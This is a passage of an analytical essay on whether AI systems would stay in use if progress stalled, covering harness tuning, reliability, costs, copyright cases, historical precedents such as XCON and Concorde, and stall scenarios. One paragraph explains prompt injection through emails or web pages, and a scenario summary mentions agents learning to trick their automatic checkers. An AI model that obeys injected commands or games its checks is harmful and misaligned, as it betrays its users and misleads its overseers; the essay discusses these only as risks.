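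*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) is more sceptical. It cites earlier comparisons that found gaps of up to 27 points between harnesses running the same model. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the gap reflects how carefully the harness was connected. In the study's own experiments, a harness could help one model and hurt another, and none was consistently best. In one comparison of two harnesses, cost differed more than scores did, with the worse harness reading 65 times as much text as the better one.

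A firm therefore has to fit its harness to its model. While progress continues, each new model undoes some of that work, so a firm has reason to wait for the next one. If progress stalled, the work would keep its value, so more of it would be worth doing.

### Repeated attempts and reliability

Another way to get more from a fixed model is to let it try several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then:

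Chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Chance that all k attempts succeed = p<sup>k</sup>

A model that succeeds at a task 60% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, and a 13% chance of succeeding in all four. The 97% figure applies where a computer can check the answer, because the program can discard failures and stop at the first success. It would make 1.6 attempts on average, so a task that costs $0.50 per attempt would cost about $0.81. The 13% figure matters to a user who can't check the answers and needs the model to be right every time.

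Real attempts are not independent. On HumanSightBench, the models failed many of the same questions in every run, and another run would probably have changed little. *Elicitation or Expansion?* examines the difference between tasks a model sometimes solves and tasks it never solves. A harness that makes a model succeed every time on a task it used to solve in one run out of ten has drawn out an existing ability, while a harness that lets it solve a task it never solved has expanded what the system can do. Gains from drawing out existing abilities would run out during a long stall, once the model reliably did everything it could sometimes do.

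Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that larger models usually handle changed conditions better and predict their own success more accurately, but are often less consistent from one run to the next. Engineers would therefore need to work on reliability separately, though a stall would at least make it easier to measure. A firm that stops checking a model's work only after 1,500 similar tasks without an error has to restart its count whenever the model changes, but could continue it for years with a fixed model.

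### Fine-tuning, smaller models and falling prices

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples, such as an insurer's past claims. It changes the parameters, so it can teach habits that are hard to put into instructions. *CoTrace* (2026) alternates between improving the harness and fine-tuning the model. It keeps a model update only if the update passes a test, then revises the harness to address the failures that remain.

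The 1% of the original computing power that Guthmann allows would cover much of this. If Claude 5.5 cost $10 billion to develop, 1% would be $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales. Smaller firms could fine-tune open-weight models for specific jobs with much less.

Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The best models would not improve, but cheaper ones could catch up with them. Cheap models have been catching up quickly, whether through distillation or other methods. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which had been the company's flagship eleven weeks earlier and costs five times as much per token. Luna scored higher on 9 of the 23 tests for which OpenAI reported results for both models, including seven of the ten that involve agents or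 professional work. It was much worse at finding facts in long texts, scoring 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%.

The price of a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI figures that the Centre for Future Generations cites. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 three years later. Some of that fall would continue after a stall, because it comes from smaller models matching what larger ones can already do, and from better chips and serving software. The part that comes from companies cutting their margins would end when prices reached the cost of running the models.

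Cheaper tokens would help the heaviest users most. A programmer who now has to save 20 minutes a day to cover the bill would have to save only four if tokens were a fifth of the price.

### Whether organisations would use the time

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks organisations have barely begun to use existing AI. He told Knowledge at Wharton at the end of 2025 that "we could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption". In a March 2026 social media post, reproduced in gentic.news' machine-written article *The AI Plateau* (2026), he wrote that existing models, with all their limitations, would still transform a substantial part of white-collar work over five to ten years as people learned to make them work in each industry.

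Mollick wrote in his newsletter the same month that remarkably little had changed in most organisations. He does not expect a stall. He argues that organisations are slow to adapt, much as factories took decades to rebuild around electric motors. In One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, he blames part of the delay on chatbots, which he considers a bad way to do real work. Most people use chatbots, often in free versions with weaker models.

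His most striking example is a three-person team at the security company StrongDM, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The team writes plans for the product, agents write the software, and other agents test it in a simulated customer environment that they build. People then look at the finished product. Each engineer should spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens. If human labor costs $1 a minute, that equals the cost of more than 16 hours of work, so the method pays only if the agents do more than two people's work for each engineer.

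There is some evidence that people get better at using the same kind of tool. Anthropic (2026) found that experienced Claude users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often (by about 10%, according to PPC Land). Some of the difference is probably selection, since people are less likely to keep using Claude if it works badly for them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) disagrees with Mollick. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he argues that big companies are slow to use AI because the models do not learn on the job, rather than because managers are stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten at this. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played. Trenton Bricken,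 then a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stalled, firms would automate white-collar tasks within five years because collecting the data would be so profitable. Patel thought that in that case less than 25% of white-collar jobs would go.

Patel wrote that in June 2025, and models have improved greatly since, but the objection does not depend only on how capable models are. Harness tuning like that in *MemoHarness* amounts to better notes for the next student. Such notes seem to work well when a computer can score the result, as in the finance tasks, but it is much less clear that they could teach a model one editor's taste. Unreliability and forgetting could therefore keep AI out of many jobs throughout a stall, and Mollick's "transform" may be too strong a word for those jobs.

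Patel expects that many tasks would still be automated, and automating even a few per cent of white-collar work would be far more than marginal. The two men disagree about how much would change, but neither predicts a dead end.

### What decays and what repair costs

The usual fix for a model's outdated knowledge is retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the request. At DeepInfra's November price for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 10,000 extra tokens of current text cost 1.3 cents. A clinic could add new treatment guidelines to each consultation for less than that. Retrieval works less well if the model misses facts in long documents, as Luna does, or if nobody realises that something has changed. A model that learned to program in 2026 could read the manual for a language released in 2034, but it would write code in that language like a beginner. Light retraining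 would fix that, at something like the $100 million a year given above for a frontier model.

The software an agent connects to also changes. When a bank updates its database or a website moves a button, the agent's instructions no longer match. The harness that scored 19.1% with one connection scored 73.4% with another, so a poor connection can greatly reduce performance, and repairing it can restore that performance without changing the model. Programmers already do this kind of maintenance on other software, and a coding agent could do some of it.

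Security is harder because a model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide a command in an email or a web page and the model may obey it. Retrieval makes this attack, called prompt injection, easier because the model reads more text from outside. Retraining on known attacks blocks them, but attackers can find new ones, and a stall would end the gains in robustness that have come with larger models. The attackers' models would also stop improving, but attackers could study the same models for years.

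The reliable defence is to limit what the model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment. This takes staff time, which usually costs more than the tokens. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can also spend money could well degrade faster than people can repair it. A program that drafts reports from a firm's own files is much less exposed.

Retrieval and retraining do not replace specialist staff, and a crash might drive those staff away. Mollick, quoted in Fortune (2026), finds it weird that AI companies are building consulting arms to help customers install systems that should be able to help with installation themselves. This suggests that deployment still needs many skilled people. Running a finished model takes fewer people, and Character.AI kept its service going after its founders left, though at a loss.

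Makers also retire old models, mainly because a newer one is better or cheaper to run. Every customer then has to test a replacement and adjust the software around it. After a stall there would be no better model, so a company would have less reason to retire a profitable one. It might still replace an expensive model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, and the smaller model would fail at some customers' tasks.

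### Copyright suits, liability and bans

A court or government could withdraw a model that works well. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to decide whether training AI on copyrighted text is fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. The case concerned ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. A contractor prepared about 25,000 training memos for ROSS using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write of points of law. The court ruled that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair.

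The court weighed four factors, and only the factual nature of the headnotes favoured ROSS. The tool was commercial and served the same purpose as Westlaw. ROSS copied whole headnotes when it could have used the court opinions, which are free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reply: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The copying also threatened Westlaw's sales and a new market in licensing headnotes as training data.

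The judges limited the ruling's reach. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports that they called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and they distinguished generative AI in a footnote. ROSS's tool returned passages from existing opinions, whereas a chatbot writes new text. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* points out that courts in the pending generative cases still have to decide how transformative such training is, and whether large numbers of competing works count as harm to the market. The part of the ruling on harm to licensing is the most likely to help authors and publishers, since they can also sell their work as training data.

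If AI companies lose lawsuits over training, what happens to existing models will depend on what the courts order. Damages for past training could bankrupt a company, but a buyer who could get the right to run its model would still want it. A yearly licence fee would make the model more expensive to run, but the buyer in the earlier invented example, who made $400 million a year, could pay up to that much each year before switching it off. Only an order to stop using or destroy the model would force its owner to withdraw it.

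The owner could then train a replacement on text it had permission to use. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, as they did until 2023, then after four years a $10 billion model would cost about $160 million to reproduce. If each halving took 16 months, it would cost $1.25 billion. A stall caused by a lack of new ideas might end these savings too, and the replacement might be worse without the copyrighted text.

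Lawsuits over harm to users usually target how a company runs its product. If OpenAI lost the cases that US states have brought over ChatGPT, it could add warnings, exclude children or block some subjects in the surrounding software. Character.AI has banned teenagers and still serves adults. Large damages could still make the service unprofitable, particularly for companion chatbots, whose users pay little.

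Bans on particular uses have a similarly narrow effect. When California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, they kept running on city streets. A law against AI medical advice, for example, would end a valuable use, but programmers could still use AI. A general prohibition like the one in the Sanders bill could satisfy condition 4 by itself, but only where governments enforced it.

### Why downloaded models are hard to withdraw

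A court can order the maker of a closed model to switch it off for everybody. The maker of an open-weight model can stop distributing its files but cannot delete the copies that people in many countries have already made. The Centre for Future Generations considers this a danger because developers and governments have less control over misuse after release.

Copies of a model's files protect users less well from the law than from the maker's bankruptcy. If a court declared a model unlawful, a hospital or bank would stop using it despite still having the files, and commercial hosts in that country would stop offering it. People might keep using it abroad, where the ruling had no force. Small models would also survive on private laptops, which nobody could realistically search. Models as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro need far more hardware, so a government that could not find every copy of the files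 could still find most of the data centres able to run them.

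## Earlier technologies that stalled, and what they left behind

Many technologies have stopped improving and many have disappeared, but few have done both while they were widely used. The nearest precedents come from AI itself, where funders have lost patience several times since the field began at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956.

### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American government agencies paid for research on translating Russian by computer. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive, and it saw no early prospect of a useful system. Translators who corrected the computer's drafts saved little or no time. In the net-gain formula, t₁ was about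 as large as t₀, so condition 2 held for most translation.

Most American funding ended, and research there stayed small for about a decade. Some people kept using machine translation, though. The US Air Force already had a Russian system running, and in 1970 it switched to a newer one, Systran, which the European Commission adopted in 1976. A Canadian program called METEO translated weather bulletins from English into French for more than twenty years, starting in 1977. Weather bulletins have a small vocabulary and repeat the same few sentence patterns, so the translations needed little correction. The Air Force could accept clumsy text because its analysts often needed only the gist. General translation by computer was not practical until new methods were developed.

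Britain had a similar setback in 1973. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. Lighthill argued that programs that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. With ten choices at each step, a six-step problem has a million possible solutions and a twelve-step problem has a trillion. The council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few universities. At one of them, Edinburgh, David Warren wrote a compiler in 1977 for Prolog, a logic-based programming language that is still used today. The government resumed large-scale funding in 1983.

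That ten-year gap is long enough to meet condition 1, but it affected only Britain, and American researchers were building the first expert systems at the time. It is also weak evidence about condition 2, because hardly anyone outside the laboratories had been using the British programs.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The closest precedent for useful AI that did not last is XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then one of the largest American computer makers, used in the 1980s. An expert system is a program that applies rules specialists have written down, usually in the form "if this is true, do that".

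DEC sold its VAX computers as collections of parts. A typical system in 1980 had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. Some orders included incompatible parts, and others left out essential ones. DEC's technical editors looked for these mistakes by hand and could not keep up. Polit, a DEC employee, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that many earlier attempts to automate the job had failed.

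John McDermott and several colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program, which they called R1. It started with the customer's order and repeatedly found and applied a rule whose conditions matched, until nothing remained to add. For instance, a rule might add a cabinet to the order if no existing one had room for a disk drive. R1 produced a corrected list of parts and a plan of where each one went.

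DEC received XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules. Most of the engineers who took it over were not AI experts, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. When Polit wrote about it a few years later, it had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 that DEC made in the United States.

*Configuration with R1/XCon*, a university teaching page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, saving $25 million a year. In other accounts, DEC claimed about $40 million. XCON averaged about 13,000 orders a year over six years, so $25 million would be roughly $1,900 an order, or somewhat less if the volume had grown by 1986. That is believable for computers that could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the figures are estimates of mistakes avoided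 and probably came from DEC. XCON's errors matter less than a chatbot's would, since a technician assembling a wrong configuration will usually notice.

The weak point of expert systems was maintenance. Polit thought it was probably their largest cost, and warned that a system nobody updates quickly becomes obsolete. DEC set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for the work. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counted 6,200 rules in XCON, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language designed to make changes easier.

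Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant 3,100 changes, or about 12 per working day. If each change took one specialist a whole day and a specialist cost $100,000 a year (both figures are invented), DEC would have needed about 12 people, at $1.2 million a year. Even at ten times that cost, maintenance would have used up only half of the claimed savings. Maintenance was a burden, but it seems unlikely to have made XCON worthless while DEC was still selling complicated computers.

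It is unclear exactly when or why DEC stopped using XCON. DEC began replacing the VAX with a new line of computers in 1992, customers were moving to smaller machines that needed less configuring, and Compaq bought DEC in 1998. XCON's rules described DEC's own parts, so they lost their value as those products went away. This suggests that DEC stopped using XCON mainly because it no longer needed the work XCON did.

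The idea lasted longer than the program. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes how AT&T built a similar system, PROSE, for telephone equipment with perhaps more than 100,000 possible configurations. Before PROSE, specifications prepared by hand usually took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory. PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button. Some of AT&T's products changed nearly as fast as DEC's, so its engineers kept the facts about products separate from the rest of the program, in a language whose software automatically flagged many contradictions. The online tools that rule out incompatible options when people order a car or laptop today are descended from these systems.

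A language model needs less of this kind of upkeep because a company can give it a new parts list as ordinary text, but it would still need trained staff, as XCON did.

### Lisp machines and the companies around them

XCON's success helped start a boom in the early 1980s, when dozens of companies sold expert systems or tools for building them. Many developers used Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research. Symbolics, Xerox and Texas Instruments made these machines.

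By the late 1980s, cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993, and a finance company bought its assets two years later for about $535,000, according to Huxiu. Symbolics' shareholders received nothing. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

The software fared better than the machines. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes how vendors such as Intellicorp and Inference Corporation moved their products to personal computers, and how an expert system called SID generated 93% of the logic gates in the processor of DEC's VAX 9000. Software Memories' *AI memories* says the vendors together accomplished little, though it lists credit decisions at American Express and airline scheduling and maintenance among the successes. Banks and insurers still run rule-based software, usually without calling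 it AI. That puts expert systems in the middle grade of outcomes, along with the spreadsheet.

Ed Zitron warns that AI chips have almost no use outside AI. The Lisp machine is a precedent, and its owners lost their money because cheaper computers could run the same programs. If cheaper hardware replaced today's chips in the same way, AI would become cheaper to use.

### Aircraft and electric motors

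Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall in AI to the one in passenger aircraft speeds. Speeds levelled off after 1960 because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which made faster aircraft impractical for passengers. Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, a 45-fold increase at nearly constant speed. Larger aircraft, longer range, better safety and lower fuel use brought fares down, and each airport made the others more useful.

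This supports the view that a technology can spread for decades after its headline measure stops improving. The comparison is slightly too favorable to a stalled AI, though, because aircraft kept improving in most respects other than speed, while a stalled model could improve only in price and in the software around it. A closer match is a single old aircraft that its owner keeps refitting. *The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2008) describes a B-52 bomber, built in the 1950s, that launched rocket planes in the 1960s and was still working in 2004, when it carried NASA's experimental X-43A into the air.

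Supersonic airliners had the opposite outcome. Concorde began passenger service in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. The British and French governments paid to develop it, but only 14 aircraft entered airline service. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large subsonic jet. Its sonic boom also kept it from flying at full speed over land, where the United States had banned civil supersonic flight in 1973. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people. British Airways and Air France withdrew Concorde in 2003, when passenger numbers were low and maintenance costs were rising. Its Soviet rival, the Tu-144, carried passengers for only a few months.

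Concorde never had a successor but flew for 27 years, so it would pass the ten-year test of lasting use if the test ignored scale. British Airways could afford to fly it because the government had paid to develop it, much as the buyer of a bankrupt AI company would not have to pay for training. But Concorde's share of air travel was always tiny, and its passengers went back to slower, far cheaper aircraft.

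Factories were slow to gain from electric motors, even though the motors worked. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. A typical factory had one big steam engine that turned every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Owners who first tried electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. By about 1920 motors supplied half of factory power, and manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the decade that followed.

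Ethan Mollick expects something like this from existing AI models. The precedent makes the delay in AI's measured gains less damning, but promoters of a useless technology can also cite it to ask for another twenty years. Electricity was also getting cheaper while factories were rebuilding, so the gains did not come from reorganisation alone.

### Busts that left something running

Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, summarise Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies. Gildea found about 200 booms that required companies to build something physical, and three in four ended in a bust, with a median fall in share prices of 58% within three years of the peak. For comparison, Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, put the fall in big AI spenders' shares at 27% by November 2026. A bust is weak evidence that people will stop using the product. British bicycle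 makers in the 1890s were among Gildea's busts, but Edgerton points out that the world has made many more bicycles than cars each year since the late 1960s.

Doctorow's favourite example of a bubble that left something behind is the optical fibre from the dot-com boom. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay it, and at the peak customers used less than 3% of the capacity, according to figures from the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures in City AM's *Why the AI boom can't be compared to the dotcom bubble*. Chi Onwurah (2026), in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, recalls that her employer, which made network equipment, failed. Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, and Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their stock market value. Suppliers had been lending customers money to buy their products, and Onwurah sees the same arrangement in Nvidia's investments in companies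 that use its chips.

The optical fiber was still in the ground after the telecom bankruptcies. Fiber lasts for decades and costs little to keep, and later owners could raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. AI chips age much faster, so a model's files are a closer parallel to the fiber.

Redpoint argues that AI differs from fibre because tenants have already committed to more than 90% of new data-centre capacity before construction starts. Those commitments depend on the tenants being able to pay, and Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars more than it has. Warren and Gildea give a better reason to distinguish AI from past busts. They estimate that AI infrastructure revenue now covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service, whereas the companies in past busts had built ahead of paying customers. To cover the capacity committed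 for the next two years, revenue would have to grow 64% a year, or about 2.7 times in total. If it doesn't, the newest data centres could stand half empty while existing demand continued.

American nuclear power stalled in the 1970s. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors, and construction almost stopped for decades. The reactors already running still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. Like a trained model, a reactor is expensive to build and fairly cheap to run, so its owner has good reason to keep it going. A government can still end such a technology, as Germany's did in 2023 when it closed the country's last three reactors while they were working.

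People who expect AI to leave nothing behind can compare it to cryptocurrency, which Doctorow put in his second kind of bubble. The combined value of all cryptocurrencies briefly reached $3 trillion in November 2021 and fell by about three quarters over the next year. Cryptocurrency also failed to become ordinary money, as many of its promoters had promised it would. But people still trade it and pay the operators of the computers that keep its records, so it would strictly pass the test of lasting use. A sceptic could fairly reply that people will pay for speculation or entertainment for a long time without getting much good from it, and some use of AI companions may belong in that category.

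### Seventy years of AI companies

The largest collection of evidence about earlier AI booms is the study of 914 companies that Huxiu published on 3 December 2026. Dongcha Beating, a Chinese publication on WeChat, compiled it from industry rankings, stock exchange lists, databases of dead companies and research reports. It looked for important companies in each of fifteen waves of AI since 1956, from expert systems to robots, and traced their funding, valuations, founders and fate. The data include 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, 613 job moves and 239 public predictions with a target year.

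The researchers' first finding is that AI almost always arrives later than predicted. They give an outcome for 124 of the predictions: 13 came true on time, 5 came true late, 17 came true in part, and 89 have not come true. For those 89, the median time elapsed is 3.7 times what the speaker allowed. They conclude that when someone promises something in three years, it usually takes ten or more. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 predictions, so the result depends heavily on one famously optimistic person.

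Self-driving cars show that a delayed technology can still arrive. Only 6 of 95 predictions about them came true, Cruise lost more than $10 billion, and funding for the field fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023. But funding reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, and Waymo, the main recipient, now runs a working taxi service.

They also found that investors usually move from one kind of AI to another and rarely leave the field. In 14 of 84 year-to-year comparisons, funding for a particular wave fell by more than half. For example, funding fell 86% for business automation after 2021 and 67% for computer vision after 2020. But total private investment in AI has not halved in any year since 2013. The researchers count only one true winter, at the end of the 1980s, when both money and people left.

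People carried skills from one wave to the next. Among founders of Chinese language-model companies, 22% came from companies in the previous wave, most often in computer vision. The share was 8.5% at American frontier labs, where most founders came from other frontier labs or large technology companies.

The researchers chose companies that mattered in each wave, so the data leave out thousands of small failures. Only 188 of the 914 companies had closed, been sold or otherwise ceased to be independent, and 97 of those did so after 2022. The earliest group contains just 25 exits up to 2009. If 15 of these were takeovers, the 60% takeover rate has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so eras are hard to compare. A database of companies is also badly suited to detecting the winters after ALPAC and Lighthill, when most of the lost funding came from governments. It also tracks owners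 and investors rather than users. Hewlett-Packard bought the data-analysis company Autonomy for about $11 billion in 2011 and wrote off $8.8 billion a year later, but a takeover like this still counts as absorption.

Investors' habit of moving their money from one technology to another may also be less reassuring this time. AI companies received 82.7% of American venture capital in 2026, up from 35.3% in 2021. Frontier model companies alone raised $294 billion in eleven months, nearly sixteen times as much as self-driving car companies. If investors lost faith in language models, other kinds of AI would have trouble absorbing that much money, and much of it would probably leave the field.

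### Why technologies disappear

Widely used technologies generally disappear for one of two reasons. Usually something better or cheaper replaces them, as word processors replaced typewriters and workstations replaced Lisp machines, and users can still do the same job. Less often a government bans them, as Germany did with its nuclear reactors.

Replacement cannot work in quite the same way during a stall, because a better AI model would end the stall. Ordinary software could still take over some of the work. A firm might use a model once to write a program that sorts its invoices, then never need the model for that job again. If this happened often, people would use the models less, but the programs would be a lasting result of AI, so condition 5 would be false.

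The remaining reason, and the one that matters for condition 2, is that the technology isn't worth its running cost. Among the cases here, machine translation in 1966 and Concorde fit this best. People gave them up for older alternatives, human translators and slower aircraft, because the newer technology cost more than it was worth to most buyers. Neither had become common, which makes sense because buyers who can see the cost and the benefit usually stop buying a poor product before it spreads very far.

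Hidden harm is the exception. Builders used asbestos widely for decades because it was cheap and resisted fire, and Edgerton lists it among the technologies that belong in any history of the twentieth century. But it caused cancers that appeared many years after exposure, and governments then banned or severely restricted it. For AI to follow this path, the loss L in the net-gain formula would have to be large and slow to appear, for instance as faults in code that companies find only after years of use. The wide use of AI today is some evidence against this but not proof, since asbestos was widely used too. Asbestos also did its job well, and its harm was a reason to stop using it, whereas condition 2 in its usual form holds that AI does the job badly.

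### How far the precedents apply

Edgerton complains that histories of technology follow the early years of things that later became important, although most inventions never find a use. Some technologies also disappear and come back, like cable television, which declined in the 1950s and returned in the 1980s. A technology that people stopped using would be easy to overlook, because few people write about forgotten products.

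The number of cases is also too small to give a useful frequency. Four technologies in this history were in wide use when some important part of their progress or construction stopped: subsonic airliners, the fibre network, nuclear power and rule-based software. None of them disappeared. If n random cases contain no disappearance, the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with them (at 95% confidence) is:

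Upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

With four cases and no disappearances, the upper limit on the disappearance rate is 53%. Bringing it below 5% would take 59 cases without a disappearance, and these four are far from a random sample. Gildea's study is large enough, but Warren and Gildea report falls in share prices, which don't measure how many people were using each technology ten years later. The reasons technologies disappeared are therefore more informative than how often they did.

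The cases also differ from current AI in ways that affect those reasons.

| Technology | Scale of use | How easily people could copy it | Range of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCON | One company | The rules described only DEC's products | One task |
| Lisp machines | A few thousand machines | Factories had to build each one | Mainly AI programming |
| Concorde | 14 aircraft in service | Production ended in 1979 | Fast travel on a few routes |
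| US nuclear power | Nearly a fifth of the country's electricity | Each reactor takes years to build | Electricity |
| Language models, 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT alone | Anyone can download an open-weight model | Writing, programming, search, translation and much else |

A technology's range of uses matters most. XCON had one job, and when DEC's products changed, it had no other use. Language models would have to fail at programming, translation and many other tasks within the same ten years. They are also easy to copy, which protects them from the loss of a single owner, whereas Concorde stopped flying once two airlines decided to give it up. The number of users protects language models less than it seems to, since most users pay nothing and could leave at no cost.

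Enthusiasts prefer to compare AI with steam or electricity, and they may be making the kind of mistake Edgerton describes. He quotes a forecaster who announced in 1948 that atomic energy and supersonic aviation would bring a fourth industrial revolution. Nuclear power now supplies a modest share of the world's electricity, and supersonic passenger service ended in 2003. The claim that a technology will have many uses is a prediction until people have kept paying for those uses, and people have been paying for language models for only about four years.

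Some of what companies now build on top of language models looks much more like XCON. An agent built around one insurer's forms, database and approval rules needs constant maintenance by a few trained people, and it would be useless to anyone else if the insurer merged or changed its systems. Many such agents could disappear in a long stall. The underlying model would still be available to other firms, whereas XCON left DEC's competitors nothing comparable.

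## Scenario studies, surveys and forecasts

Several groups have written detailed scenarios in which AI progress stalls, and in all of them people keep using existing AI. Surveys and forecasting sites provide numerical estimates, but most of these are for other questions, such as when AI will match human ability.

### AI-Fizzle and Plateau

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sketched five directions AI could take. In the least dramatic, which they called AI-Fizzle, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon but still has a significant effect, which in their view distinguishes this scenario from a "cryptocurrency fizzle". AI replaces or improves some share of human jobs and raises productivity, and people are disappointed only because they had expected something like the industrial revolution.

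Aaronson and Barak suggest two ways this could come about. One is political. They compare AI to nuclear power, whose early promise is still mostly unfulfilled decades later, a failure many people blame more on politics than on engineering. The other is that each gain in reliability could take far more data and computing power than the last. People would then remain more reliable and more energy-efficient than AI at most jobs, and firms in many fields would have no reason to use it. This is close to condition 2, except that condition 2 covers nearly every task, not just many fields. The energy part of the argument looks weak in 2026, when a heavy user of coding agents uses perhaps 14 cents of electricity a day, but the reliability part is still an open question.

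Others have since used the term more broadly. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle*, an entry on a discussion site where many members worry about advanced AI, applies it to any future in which AI affects civilisation less than the industrial or computer revolution did. By that definition, AI could become as important as the telephone and still count as a fizzle.

The "Plateau" scenario in *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is a story about AI progress stalling that runs from mid-2025 to 2029. Developers use up the good text on the internet, and synthetic data turns out to be expensive and ineffective. They train agents with automatic checkers, but the agents learn to trick the checkers instead of mastering the tasks. Investors lose patience. In early 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt with a training run that uses five times the computing power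 of any public model.

CFG wrote two endings. In "A bright winter" the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and many start-ups close or become consultancies. Coding assistants, research tools and digital companions still have tens of millions of users each. Free open models keep prices low, doctors use AI for diagnoses and learn to check its recommendations, and investors cautiously return during 2028. In the other ending the run succeeds, so the stall ends within months, and the trouble comes from criminals who get hold of powerful open models.

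The plateau CFG described was supposed to be visible by late 2026, and it wasn't. But the think tank's judgement about AI's usefulness doesn't depend on that date. CFG considers a future without disruption unlikely even if AI stops improving, because wide adoption of existing systems would be enough to change how people work.

### Two British scenarios, three years apart

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, has written two scenarios of a disappointing future for AI. The first, "AI Disappoints", is one of five in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials wrote in 2023 for a summit on AI safety. The second is "Slow Burn", from June 2026.

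| | AI Disappoints | Slow Burn |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 2023 | 2026 |
| AI in 2030 | Makes factual mistakes, struggles with complex reasoning, needs close oversight | Beats experts at programming and cybersecurity, writes nearly all code, needs occasional help |
| Financial shock | Brief crisis in 2025 | Market correction in 2028, mostly over by 2030 |
| Use in 2030 | Medium among skilled people, large firms and start-ups, low elsewhere | Widespread, but with limits on what AI may do alone |
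| Effect on the economy | Marginal productivity gains | Minimal uplift |

AI Disappoints comes closer to a dead end than any other scenario here. Late and inaccurate products set off the 2025 crisis, and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. Many firms get little from AI because their data are in poor order and their staff lack the skills. Most AI still in use is simple machine learning, and some companies hide the AI in their products to avoid putting customers off. Even so, the officials assumed that by 2030 better systems would be quietly returning in ordinary software.

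Events so far have contradicted the scenario. AI companies received most American venture capital in 2026, and that year's models already handled long programming tasks that models in the scenario still cannot do in 2030.

In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, when developers run short of computing power and of good data for specialised work. AI remains weak at open-ended tasks and at keeping skills it picks up after release. Legal liability, public opposition and doubts about reliability lead organisations to restrict its use, so the economy gains little. The officials think the economic legacy could still be modest by 2040 if these obstacles persist, and compare it to the spread of information technology in the 1990s. They also warn that a slowdown could end suddenly, because developers would keep looking for methods that depend less on scale, and that institutions that had stopped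 paying attention would be unprepared.

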